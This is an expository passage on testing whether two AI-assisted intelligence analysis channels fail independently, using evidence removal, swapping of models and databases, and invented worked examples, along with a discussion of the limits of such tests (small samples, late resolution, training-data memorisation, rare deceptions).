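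Removing real evidence shows what each conclusion depends on. Staff delete everything from one origin, using provenance records to find the copies, regenerate the summaries and rerun the channels. Suppose two channels that read written reports give these probabilities of an attack:

| Removed | Channel C | Channel D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 55% |
| Liaison officer's reports | 35% | 30% |
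| Reports based on satellite images | 40% | 54% |
| Reports based on intercepts | 59% | 38% |

The images mainly affect C's estimate and the intercepts mainly affect D's, so the channels look fairly separate. But without the liaison officer's information, both estimates of the chance of an attack fall by 25 points, to 50% or lower. The staff should find out how she knows about the hospital before treating the agreement between C and D as confirmation.

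The Decoder reports that METR recommends that AI developers run a similar test by removing parts of the training data and studying how a model's behavior changes. An agency that buys a finished model can't do this itself, but it could ask the vendor for results.

### Exchanging models and data

If two channels share several components, staff can replace those components one at a time. Suppose channels C and D use related models and overlapping databases, and have a CAPA score of 0.60 on past questions. Staff rerun D with an unrelated model, then with a separate database, then with both.

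| Change to channel D | CAPA with channel C |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Unrelated model | 0.55 |
| Separate database | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.20 |

In this invented case, most of the agreement comes from the data, so buying a second vendor's model would achieve little. If the results in the two middle rows were swapped, the agency should change the model first. The remaining 0.20 may come from questions that are hard for everyone, or from a link missing from the inventory.

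The same method works for prompts and people. Another office can write D's prompts, or a different captain can review its drafts. Some exchanges are impossible. For example, a program that reads intercepts can't interpret satellite images, but both channels can still be tested with different tasking.

### What the tests can miss

No public account appears to describe a working intelligence fusion system tested in these ways. The closest published work tests programs or language models on problems with known answers. Agencies may have classified results, but outsiders can't rely on them.

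The first difficulty is the small number of cases. If the failure rate is 5% and β is 0.2, an agency needs 257 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one joint failure. Seeing one still wouldn't show that the channels are dependent, because independent channels would produce at least one about 47% of the time. With only 40 past questions, channels with a β of 0.2 would show no joint failures 63% of the time, and the staff might wrongly conclude that they are independent.

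Strategic questions also resolve late. An enemy's reason for moving a brigade may stay secret for decades, and by then the agency will have replaced both models. Smaller questions, such as whether the units left when the road closures ended, resolve within days, but a channel that predicts movements well may still misjudge intent. An agency would be wise to assume a high β, perhaps 0.5, until tests provide enough evidence to justify a lower one.

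The past cases may also be in the models' training data. If two models have both memorized how a crisis ended, they will both answer correctly, and the test will hide a weakness that matters when nobody knows the outcome. To avoid this, staff can use unpublished cases or events from after both models' training ended. Changing names and dates helps less, because a model may still recognize a famous battle from its outline.

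The most serious gap is that a test that uses ordinary questions may include none of the cases in which channels fail together. Suppose 1% of cases involve a skillful deception that fools both channels 60% of the time. In the other 99%, each channel fails 5% of the time and β is 0.05. Deception then causes more than half of all joint failures, but a random sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of including no deception.

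Nuclear operating data have a similar gap. The NRC's data for 2006 to 2020 include no failure like the one at Sequoyah, where different types of pumps failed from a common cause, so an analyst who looked only at those 15 years would not learn that such a failure had happened.

An agency can partly fill the gap by having a separate team build deceptions for the test database. For the brigade, the team might move a hospital forward, silence the radios and add a false agent's report, then check whether any channel still lists a feint as a possibility. The team should not use the same AI model as the channels, because it might design only deceptions that the model can already recognize.
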